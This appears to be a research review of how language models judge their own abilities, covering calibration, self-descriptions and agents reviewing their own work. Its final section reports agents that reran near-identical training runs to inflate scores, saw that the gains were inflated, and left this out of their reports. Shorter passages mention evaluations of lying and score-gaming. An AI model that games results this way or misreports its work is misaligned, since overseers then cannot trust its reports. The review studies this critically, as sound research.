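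Suppose a model answers 100 questions on a topic where it never received feedback. It answers 60 of them the same way each time it is asked and gets 48 right. It guesses among four options on the other 40 and gets 10 right. Before training, it states 95% confidence in every answer. Training on other topics teaches it to state 80% when its answers are consistent and 25% when it is guessing.

| | Before training | After training |
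|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.37 | 0 |
| AUROC on all 100 questions | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| AUROC on the 60 consistent answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in the 12 consistent errors | 95% | 80% |

Every overall measure improves a great deal, but the model still can't tell the 12 consistent errors from the 48 consistent right answers.

The perfect calibration in this example also requires consistent answers to be right as often on the new topic as on the training topics. If only 30 of the 60 consistent answers were right, the model's calibration error after training would be 0.18. Kadavath and colleagues found that ranking partly transferred while calibration suffered, as one would expect if the accuracy of consistent answers changes between topics.

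Lee and Lee's results fit the part of the inference about lower confidence. They trained three models on mathematics with RLCR and tested them on other subjects. This training lowered calibration error by 0.12 to 0.29 but raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Their method, which also asks the model how sure it is of its reasoning, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error further, from 0.20 to 0.16, but left its AUROC at 0.54.

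The larger gains in AUROC that Damani and colleagues found are compatible with the inference, since using consistency would produce them. But they don't confirm it, because a model would also rank its answers better if it had learned to recognise some of its consistent errors, or had learned which subjects are hard. The evidence from Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues that decisions depend on the model's own ability could have the same explanations, because a model's consistency is specific to that model.

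A withheld-topic experiment like the one described earlier could separate these possibilities if it used only questions that a model answers consistently. Researchers would ask each withheld question perhaps 50 times and keep those that got the same answer at least 45 times. Common misconceptions would be a good source of questions, since the test needs many that the model consistently gets wrong.

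The main measure would be the AUROC for how well the model's confidence separates consistent right answers from consistent errors. The researchers would have to ask for confidence in the same way before and after training. If partial feedback reduced calibration error but left this AUROC near 0.5, the inference would hold. If the AUROC rose well above 0.5, training would have taught the model something about its errors that consistency doesn't reveal.

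The answer may differ between calculations, which a model can check by reasoning, and recalled facts, which it often can't. The experiment should therefore report results for the two separately and use models that can reason before stating their confidence.

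## Self-descriptions learned from text about AI

A language model can answer "Can you do this?" without using an internal signal or a record of its own results. Its training text contains many statements about what AI systems can and can't do, and the model can repeat whatever usually follows such a question. If someone asks the payroll agent whether it can move records into a new database, it may say no if its training text on the subject was mostly complaints about chatbots corrupting data, or yes if it was mostly announcements of new database agents. Neither answer depends on whether this agent would succeed. Ackerman distrusts models' self-reports in general for a similar reason.

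A model's description of its own abilities can also come from fine-tuning. The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Has Impostor Syndrome* (2023) describes how ChatGPT answered questions about its abilities with stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", and gave shaky answers even about tasks it could easily do. New abilities make such self-descriptions less accurate. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, learned arithmetic, translation and programming, which its engineers had not necessarily foreseen. If GPT-3 had described itself from text about GPT-2, its weaker predecessor, it would have left those abilities out.

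### Which stage of training supplies the words

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the origin of one kind of self-description, statements about being conscious. She used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers released versions saved during training. She counted the relevant phrases in four bodies of training text. She also ran forty test items on 66 versions from pretraining and on OLMo 2 after each of three later training stages, collecting about 90,000 responses.

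The standard wording for denying consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for supervised fine-tuning. According to Šekrst, these dialogues typically total 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining, or about one token for every 6,700. Yet fine-tuning on them made speaking in the first person as an AI the default. Preference optimisation, which later trains the model to favour the better of two responses, then suppressed other affirmative claims.

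The new self-descriptions depended heavily on format. Chat systems insert hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Without these markers, the trained models mostly described themselves as they had before fine-tuning. The markers affected the answers more than any of Šekrst's rewordings of the question.

A developer could train a model to make a claim about its abilities in the same way. Suppose the assistant says in many fine-tuning dialogues that it can't open spreadsheets, and the developer later adds a tool that opens them. The model may keep saying it can't. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence about a system's state only if it refers to that system and depends on that state. The spreadsheet denial fails the second condition, because the model would say it with or without the tool. A trained claim that it *can* open spreadsheets would fail for the same reason. Šekrst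 likewise considers trained denials of consciousness no better as evidence than trained affirmations.

Šekrst's results show that a small amount of chosen text can determine a model's self-descriptions. But she did not study claims about ability, and her models had only 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so her results don't show how often this happens with such claims in the much larger commercial models.

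### Whether the description fits the model

If a model's self-description comes from general text about AI, it should fit other models about as well as it fits the model giving it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) with nine behavioural evaluations, which covered demographic bias, ability in academic subjects, giving in to pressure from a user, gaming a scoring rule, lying, and misconduct by agents. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones, each of which they ran with and without reasoning.

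Each evaluation measures the rate of a behavior under many conditions. The test of giving in to pressure, for example, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many academic subjects. The model predicts its rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero.

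Blandfort and Pawar then changed who the question was about while keeping the information the same, a version of the other-predictor control described earlier.

| Source of the prediction | Average over evaluations | Ability in academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
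| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, shown the same questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

When the models were asked directly about their own behaviour, their answers predicted almost nothing about it. Showing them the test questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked just as well, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the other models' behaviour.

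On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models did predict lower rates when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic agent, by 15 percentage points on average. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure on any subject, so its predictions gave no ranking of the subjects.

The leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This fits their results, but unlike Šekrst, who traced denials of consciousness to particular text, they did not trace the predictions to their source.

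#### Conduct and ability

Eight of the nine evaluations measure a model's conduct in a situation rather than its abilities. Poor knowledge of conduct doesn't imply poor knowledge of ability. Output consistency usually predicts whether a factual answer is right, but there may be no similar signal for whether a model will give in when a user objects. Training also gives models an incentive to describe their conduct favourably that doesn't apply in the same way to, say, their knowledge of geology.

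The evaluation of academic subjects does measure ability, but it leaves little room for self-knowledge to show. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between its rates and the average of other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. For academic subjects the share is about 0.04, so r is about 98% of c. Models find nearly the same subjects hard, and a model that knew its own strengths perfectly would predict its results hardly better than one that knew what is hard for AI in general. The near tie between 0.43 and 0.40 is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge of ability.

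The correlation for direct self-reports was only 0.06, even though the models could have done well just by knowing which subjects are hard for AI. They had some of this knowledge, because the correlation rose to 0.29 when they had to choose which of two subjects they would do better in. But a model that states its ability in a subject from a description alone is inaccurate even about the strengths and weaknesses it shares with other models.

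### Training on the model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections, and fine-tuning teaches it to state 30%. If the same fine-tuning lowers the true rate to 20%, the stated rate is now 10 points too high, although it still matches the old record. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues had the same problem when they trained models to imitate correct decisions about which tasks to attempt.

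The training also had narrow effects. Models trained on rates for whole conditions got better at stating rates from a description, but not at making predictions when they saw the exact questions. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts, but not about rates. Neither kind of training transferred broadly to other evaluations.

Blandfort and Pawar propose that a model's activations, while it processes a prompt, contain information about how it will respond, and that training can teach the model to report this information. On their account, a rate over hundreds of prompts is not represented while the model processes any one of them, so training can only teach the model to memorise it. They leave open whether some form of introspection could support broader self-descriptions, and Shiller likewise finds no definitive answer on introspection itself.

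If the explanation is right, "Will you succeed at this job?" is a better question to train on than "How good are you at database work?", because the first is about a prompt the model is processing and the second is about its success rate.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models on a wider range of questions about themselves. Their benchmark has nine types of question, including how likely the model is to answer a problem correctly and whether a given edit to the prompt would change its answer. In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would not change.

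Raw accuracy can be misleading on such questions. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure skill, which is the improvement over a simple rule based only on the model's overall rates. Always predicting no change then has zero skill.

Reinforcement learning on a mixture of these questions raised average skill in all three models tested: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers took the correct answers for training from each model's behaviour before training began, which could have taught the model to describe how it used to behave. But they scored the trained models against their current behaviour, so the gains were real. Updating the answers during training made no significant difference, presumably because the models' behaviour changed less than in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment.

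Learning one type of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not carry over like this. Training on long simulated conversations with agents improved two of the models on the benchmark and made Qwen3-8B worse.

Zeng and colleagues asked trained models to predict each other's behaviour to see whether the gains were specific to the model. Qwen predicted how often an edit would change Llama's answer better than Llama did. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, however, did have an advantage in predicting themselves. Overall, accuracy depended at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whose behaviour it was predicting. The comparison doesn't settle whether models have an advantage in predicting their own success, where they might have more information to use.

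If a model relies on general knowledge about AI, that knowledge may be out of date, because its training text covers only systems that existed before the cutoff.

### Underestimates from outdated text

Variengien (2026) ran a quick experiment alone for *LLMs don't know who they are*. He asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally give a model this information. They identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier within it, such as Haiku or the larger Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

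Models also have trouble recognising their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could tell their own text from that of others. Blandfort and Pawar summarise the results as rarely above chance, and note that other researchers have reported better ones. A model with this weakness might not recognise logs of its past work as evidence about itself.

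Variengien also asked models to estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku is Anthropic's small tier. By the two-agent argument, if their true scores were 12 points apart, at least one estimate would be off by at least 6 points.

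One would expect models that learned about AI from the same text to give similar estimates. An undated blog post, *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, estimated when that text ends by finding the date after which models did worse on multiple-choice quizzes about daily news. It puts the end at around late December 2025 for every Anthropic model from Opus 4.7 onwards, an estimate its author calls speculative. If this also holds for the models in Variengien's December 2026 post, the newest text about AI they had learned from was about a year old.

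The highest score on this scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored about 10 points more than its o1-mini, from September 2024. A leading model that assumes it is as good as the best system in year-old text would rate itself about 14 points too low. A small model's true score is lower, so with the same assumption it would underrate itself by less, and might even rate itself too high. The lag could also be longer than a year, since much writing about AI concerns systems that were already old at the time.

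#### Why self-testing changed little

Variengien gave the models web access and programming tools so that they could test themselves, but they barely revised their estimates. Most of the revision came from finding out when their training text ended and inferring that they must be newer than that.

That inference is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish one model from another. If Fable and Haiku have the same cutoff date, they should make the same correction, so their estimates would stay as similar as before.

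The tests themselves might have had little effect, for at least two reasons. A model that writes twenty hard problems and solves fifteen can't convert that result into a score without data on how models with known scores do on the same twenty. And although Epoch publishes scores on the web, a model can't identify its own without information about which version it is.

Variengien points out that these models have solved very hard tasks in millions of training episodes, yet their self-descriptions seem to reflect none of it. He suggests that pretraining text about earlier models may shape these self-descriptions more than the models' own behaviour does. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have taught the models to be modest, or they may have a poor understanding of the index, an open-ended scale on which 150 has no obvious meaning. Researchers could test the role of text by training two copies of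 a model on data that differed only in how capable it described AI systems as being. If the copies did equally well on tasks but rated themselves differently, the text would be the cause.

### Low general estimates and high specific ones

Models may draw on different sources when they judge their general ability and when they judge their performance on a particular task. This could explain why Variengien's result seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues and others found on particular tasks. A model asked about its general ability has little to use except what it has read about AI. If the question is about a particular task, the model's estimate can reflect how familiar the task looks and how strongly the model favours one answer. It can also reflect a habit of stating high confidence, which right-or-wrong rewards did nothing to discourage.

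Suppose a model would succeed at 60 of 100 database jobs. It was trained on reports that AI agents complete about 40% of such jobs, so when someone asks how good it is at database work, it answers 40%, which is 20 points too low. When it is shown the same 100 jobs one at a time, each seems familiar, and its estimated chance of success averages 85%, which is 25 points too high.

The harm depends on which estimate it uses and on the stakes. The table shows the total result of accepting or declining all 100 jobs under the contracts from the first section.

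| | Failure costs $1 | Failure costs $3 |
|---|---|---|
| General estimate, 40% | Declines all and makes $0 | Declines all and makes $0 |
| Estimate for each job, 85% | Accepts all and makes $20 | Accepts all and loses $60 |

A consistency test can detect this kind of conflict, because the average of the separate estimates should equal the general estimate. Here the average and the general estimate differ by 45 points, so at least one of them must be off by 22.5 points or more.

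In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of academic ability, the model predicted higher scores when it was named as the subject than when the subject was AI agents in general. Variengien instead compared the model's predictions with its true level. A model whose information about AI is a year out of date can rate itself above the typical agent and still rate itself too low.

Researchers have not yet asked the same models both questions about the same tasks, so the idea that the answers draw on different sources is still a hypothesis. If it is right, giving a model newer text about AI should raise its general estimate of its abilities but change its confidence on individual tasks little.

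### Telling a model its measured results

A developer can correct an outdated self-description by writing the model's name and test results into the system prompt. If the database agent reads there that it completes 60% of such jobs, it can accept them when failure costs $1 and decline them when failure costs $3. It can't do better than that without distinguishing one job from another. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that a system that can look up its own record could describe itself accurately without introspection.

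Their experiment also shows how much can be predicted from such a record. In one version, they showed each model its own measured rates for some conditions and asked it to predict the rates for the others. In another, they gave the same record to a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, and told it whose record it was.

| Source of the prediction | Average over evaluations | Ability in academic subjects |
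|---|---|---|
| The model, without its record | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, with its record on other conditions | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the same record | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The record of a model's past results helped the model predict its own performance, but it helped an outsider more. In academic subjects, though, knowing its results in some subjects barely helped a model predict how it would do in the rest. Other models' results in those remaining subjects had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's own. A developer who hasn't tested a model in pharmacology would therefore do better to give it similar models' pharmacology results than its own results in twenty other subjects.

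That only works if someone has graded some model on pharmacology. Nobody can tell good merger advice from bad, so no results exist for it. Where results do exist, they cover only the tasks in the test. An agent can't tell from a rate of 60% on moves between two common databases how it will do with a firm's private software, and the figure may mislead it if it treats every database job as the same kind of work.

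A scorecard in the system prompt can also go out of date, as text about AI does, because a new model version or a new tool can make last month's figure wrong. A careful developer would date each result and describe what was tested, so that the agent has some way to notice when a job falls outside the tests. The scorecard gives no probability for such a job, so the agent has to rely on its internal signals, what it has read, or trying the work.

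## Learning limits from attempts, outcomes and self-review

An agent that tries a job sees things that no scorecard contains. The payroll agent might get an error message after its first command, or find that nobody documented the old database. If someone later tells it whether the migration worked, it can also compare that outcome with its prediction. Barkan and colleagues first measured how well models predict success without either kind of evidence, then tested whether they learn from it.

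### Predictions before an attempt

Their first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The researchers showed a model each task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The instructions warned that a failure after a prediction of success would have very bad consequences. The model then attempted the task in a separate conversation. They switched off hidden reasoning in models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

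Every tested model in the three families (Llama, GPT and Claude) overestimated its success rate, though most ranked tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. More capable Llama and GPT models predicted their own success no better than less capable ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and task ranking, measured by AUROC, appeared to improve. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

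### Contracts with visible results

In the contract experiment from the first section, a model received nine contracts in a row. Whenever it accepted one, it was told whether its code had passed and how much money it had made so far. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the prompt, and the instructions described failing an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

To make half the contracts solvable, Barkan and colleagues drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts. The researchers replaced some tasks when testing GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Because the models succeeded and failed at the same tasks, a model could have made the maximum profit just by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general. The experiment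 can therefore test whether models use experience, but not whether they know their own particular strengths.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective with experience, and from about the fifth contract it accepted roughly half, the share it could do. Its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. GPT-4.1, however, kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models became worse at ranking tasks as they gained experience.

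A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, by changing how much confidence it requires before accepting a contract. Suppose 50 of 100 contracts are solvable, and an accepted contract earns $1 if the model solves it and loses $1 if it doesn't. The model states 95% confidence in 40 of the solvable contracts and 25 of the unsolvable ones, and 80% in the other 35, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. If it accepts every contract, it breaks even. If it accepts only those it rated at 95%, it wins $40 and loses $25, for a profit of $15. Its confidence estimates are the same in both cases.

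The models' stated probabilities changed less than their decisions. After eight contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. Eight results are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they can show that an estimate is far off. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would fail four or more of eight accepted contracts only about once in 2,700 runs.

Barkan and colleagues explain the gap between the models' stated confidence and their decisions by risk aversion. Each model accepted contracts fairly consistently above some threshold of stated confidence, which the researchers used to work out how the model weighed losses against gains. A model that accepts only at 80% or above behaves as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. All the models were risk-averse by this measure.

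Another possible explanation is that a model has learned to discount its own numbers, so it treats a stated 80% as an even chance but still writes 80%. If so, its choices reveal more about its estimate of its own abilities than its statements do. The results would then resemble those of Benson and Önkal's forecasters, whose stated probabilities hardly improved when outcomes were their only feedback.

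A model keeps what it learns this way only while the record stays in its prompt, because its weights don't change. It also gets no result from a contract it declines, so the hot stove effect can keep it too cautious.

Improving at a task through experience may also be difficult. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that the models improved by learning from earlier games.

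### Confidence during a long job

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, and after each one it stated its chance of success. Nobody told it how it was doing, but it could see the code and the results of its commands.

For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The final estimate, made after the agent had submitted its work, ranked tasks significantly better than the first estimate for only four models. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the others.

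The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so their ranking of their attempts improved at first. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps the ranking was worse than at the start. This may be because a failing agent also completes many steps, and a long record of completed steps looks like progress. When the researchers asked the models to reflect on their submitted work, several Sonnet models ranked their attempts much better again.

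Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually moved in the opposite direction. They had a second copy of the model read the agent's record a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a programming task. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, while the true success rate was 27%. Its average estimate must have been about right at some point between the last two readings, but its AUROC was 0.52 at both, so it could barely distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Its confidence had fallen slightly more on the successful runs.

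Gemini 3 Pro did learn something from the record, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it still overestimated its success by 45 percentage points at the last reading. The two studies used different tasks and models, and the confidence ratings came from the working agent in one and an observer in the other, so they don't show why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. In both studies, a change in confidence was often a poor guide to whether the agent would succeed.

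### Newer agents on command-line tasks

More recent agents have also been overconfident. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested two models with 9 billion parameters and one much larger model, GLM-5.2, on command-line tasks such as configuring servers and repairing software. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They then ran 32 attempts at each task to measure expected accuracy.

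The table shows the results on two benchmarks, TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: success rate | 42% | 55% | 73% |
| TBLite: overconfidence | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |
| TBLite: stated confidence | 80% | 77% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | 22% | 32% | 62% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence | 41 points | 24 points | 15 points |
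| Terminal-Bench 2.1: stated confidence | 63% | 56% | 77% |

Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for command-line work. On TBLite, this training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered stated confidence by only 3, so most of the fall in overconfidence came from the model getting better at the tasks. GLM-5.2's stated confidence was higher than either small model's, and it was less overconfident only because it succeeded more often. A developer who sees calibration improve from one model to the next should check whether self-assessment improved or only the success rate did. Improvement that comes only from a higher success rate won't extend to tasks on which the model hasn't become more capable.

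On the second, harder benchmark, the models' confidence fell 80% to 90% as much as their success rates did. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's test, the trained people's confidence changed only 30% as much as their accuracy between easy and hard questions. The comparison is rough because each model's figure comes from just two sets of tasks, but it suggests that much of the models' error is a fairly constant amount of overconfidence, which a record of outcomes could correct.

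On individual tasks, the estimates could be much worse. For a task involving a server that checks users' access tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, which was close to its estimate, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. The two models are a real example of the two-agent argument, since they reported the same chance of success but had very different success rates.

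### When checking is easier than doing

An agent might grade its own work where nobody else does, which is most useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The payroll agent can add up all the salaries in the old and new databases and compare the totals. If they differ, something has gone wrong, even if the agent doesn't know what. Such checks work on jobs unlike any scored in training, because the agent doesn't have to judge how good its work looks.

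A check is informative only if it is more likely to pass right work than wrong work. Let p be the share of work that is right, a the chance that the reviewer passes right work, and b the chance that it passes wrong work. Then

chance that work is right, given that it passed = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a and b are equal, this is just p, and the review has added nothing.

A reviewer can miss an agent's errors if it has the same blind spot. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 database migrations right. In 30 of its 40 failures, it misreads what a column of the old database means, and in the other 10, it accidentally skips some rows. A second copy of the model reviews all 100 jobs. It notices the skipped rows but misreads the column in the same way, so it passes 90 jobs, of which 60, or 67%, are right.

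The review can still do harm by raising confidence too far. If the agent believes its reviews catch nine errors in ten, it expects only 4 of its 40 errors to get through, so it expects 60 of every 64 accepted jobs, or 94%, to be right. The review has then raised the agent's confidence by 34 points but the success rate among accepted jobs by only 7.

To catch the misread column, the agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own reading. It could calculate one employee's pay from the new database and compare it with last month's payslip. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study of 936 research agents that supports this. Agents that reviewed only a paper's text missed errors in the code behind it. Running the code and data caught flaws that those reviews had missed.

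### How well agents judge their own work

Kaddour and colleagues tested self-review on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. One copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began. Another copy reviewed the finished repair, and could read the files but not run the tests. In a second version, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

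| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

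An ordinary review helped little, rating 72% of failed repairs at least 70% likely to be right. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair anchors the reviewer, so the reviewer looks for signs that the repair is right and rarely tries to prove it wrong.

Asking for bugs reduced this share to 45% and lowered every model's average estimate, but all three averages were still at least 20 points too high. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change that added a field to a library catalogue's search an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the field from the results, and gave the change a 25% chance. The repair failed. In another case, the reviewer looking for bugs found only minor concerns and gave an 85% chance to a repair that also failed.

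Searching for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by about the same amount on good and bad repairs. Adjusting its ordinary estimates using the known outcomes worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30. The other two models lost more confidence on bad repairs than on good ones. This suggests that the search found real faults, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

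Unlike relabelling, the prompt needs no outcomes. But on tasks that nobody can grade, nobody would know whether the prompt had lowered confidence by the right amount.

Asking another company's model may not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. They were presumably mostly predicting success, since Gemini's average estimate was 99%. After a search for bugs, they agreed in only 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, and every combination was overconfident.

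#### Choosing among several attempts

An agent can also use self-review to choose the best of several attempts, which doesn't require accurate probabilities. Suvarna and colleagues gave each of their models the records of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and had the model score every attempt from 0 to 1. They then checked whether the highest-scoring attempt had succeeded.

On TBLite, choosing an attempt at random would succeed 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would succeed 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% when judging its own attempts, closing 28% of the gap between random and perfect choice. GLM-5.2 reached 65% on the same attempts, closing 53% of the gap. Even the small model therefore chose better than chance when reviewing its own work, without being told which attempts had succeeded. However, the records included outputs and error messages from the computer, so the model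 had more to go on than its own opinion.

The review failed badly on one task, which involved registering a model with the software MLflow. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only 1 of 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes. Before starting, it had estimated its chance of success at 18%, which was too high but much closer to the true rate of 3% than its reviews were. As in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, seeing plausible work seems to have made the model's judgement worse.

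The reviewers in this test could only read the records. Suvarna and colleagues suggest letting a reviewer write and run its own tests, which would separate its ability to check work from the limits of having only records to read.

### Finding a fault and acting on it

Noticing a fault is useful only if the agent acts on it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's own authors graded its answer. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the question.

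They did this for two papers, using Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments, and five days, later extended to six. It could send drafts to a reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a conference's review form. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the engineering, but the human experts rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' own reviewer had never recommended acceptance either, and it had found many of the faults that the experts later raised. For example, an expert criticised one paper for studying character traits that seemed hand-picked, and the agents' reviewer had also used the word "hand-picked".

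The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think part of the problem was that the agents gave the most serious faults similar weight to the many minor ones listed alongside them in the reviews. The agents also relied too heavily on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Neither agent changed its basic approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all the same problems.

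The agents did correct themselves when an experiment gave a clear result. One dropped its main claim after a fair comparison with a rival method contradicted it. The other got a result that seemed to reverse its findings, checked the statistics and found an error. They had more trouble acting on criticisms that no single experiment could settle, such as that the data were too artificial to support any conclusion. This distinction is tentative because it rests on only two papers, but it matches the difference between checking a multiplication and judging merger advice.

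*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account in AI as Normal Technology by members of the same team, reports that the researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they had become locked into a view and couldn't use feedback that contradicted it.

These results also don't show that the agents' reviewer was a good judge. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To test whether it could recognise good research, someone would have to give it both papers that experts had accepted and papers they had rejected.

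Inc. Russia reports a similar weakness in a test at Carnegie Mellon University, where nine AI systems produced 135 papers on open scientific problems. Among the most common faults were weak self-checking and recording problems instead of fixing them. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, although it was also one of the nine systems and came out best. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality about two thirds of the time.

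### When the final report leaves out what the agent noticed

An agent may recognise a weakness while it works and leave it out of its report. Epoch AI saw this when it tested whether agents could invent a language-model training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The two agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the published method, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

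Both agents' reports made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeated runs only briefly, and only for some of the measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention them. The reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods contributed little or were based on earlier work.

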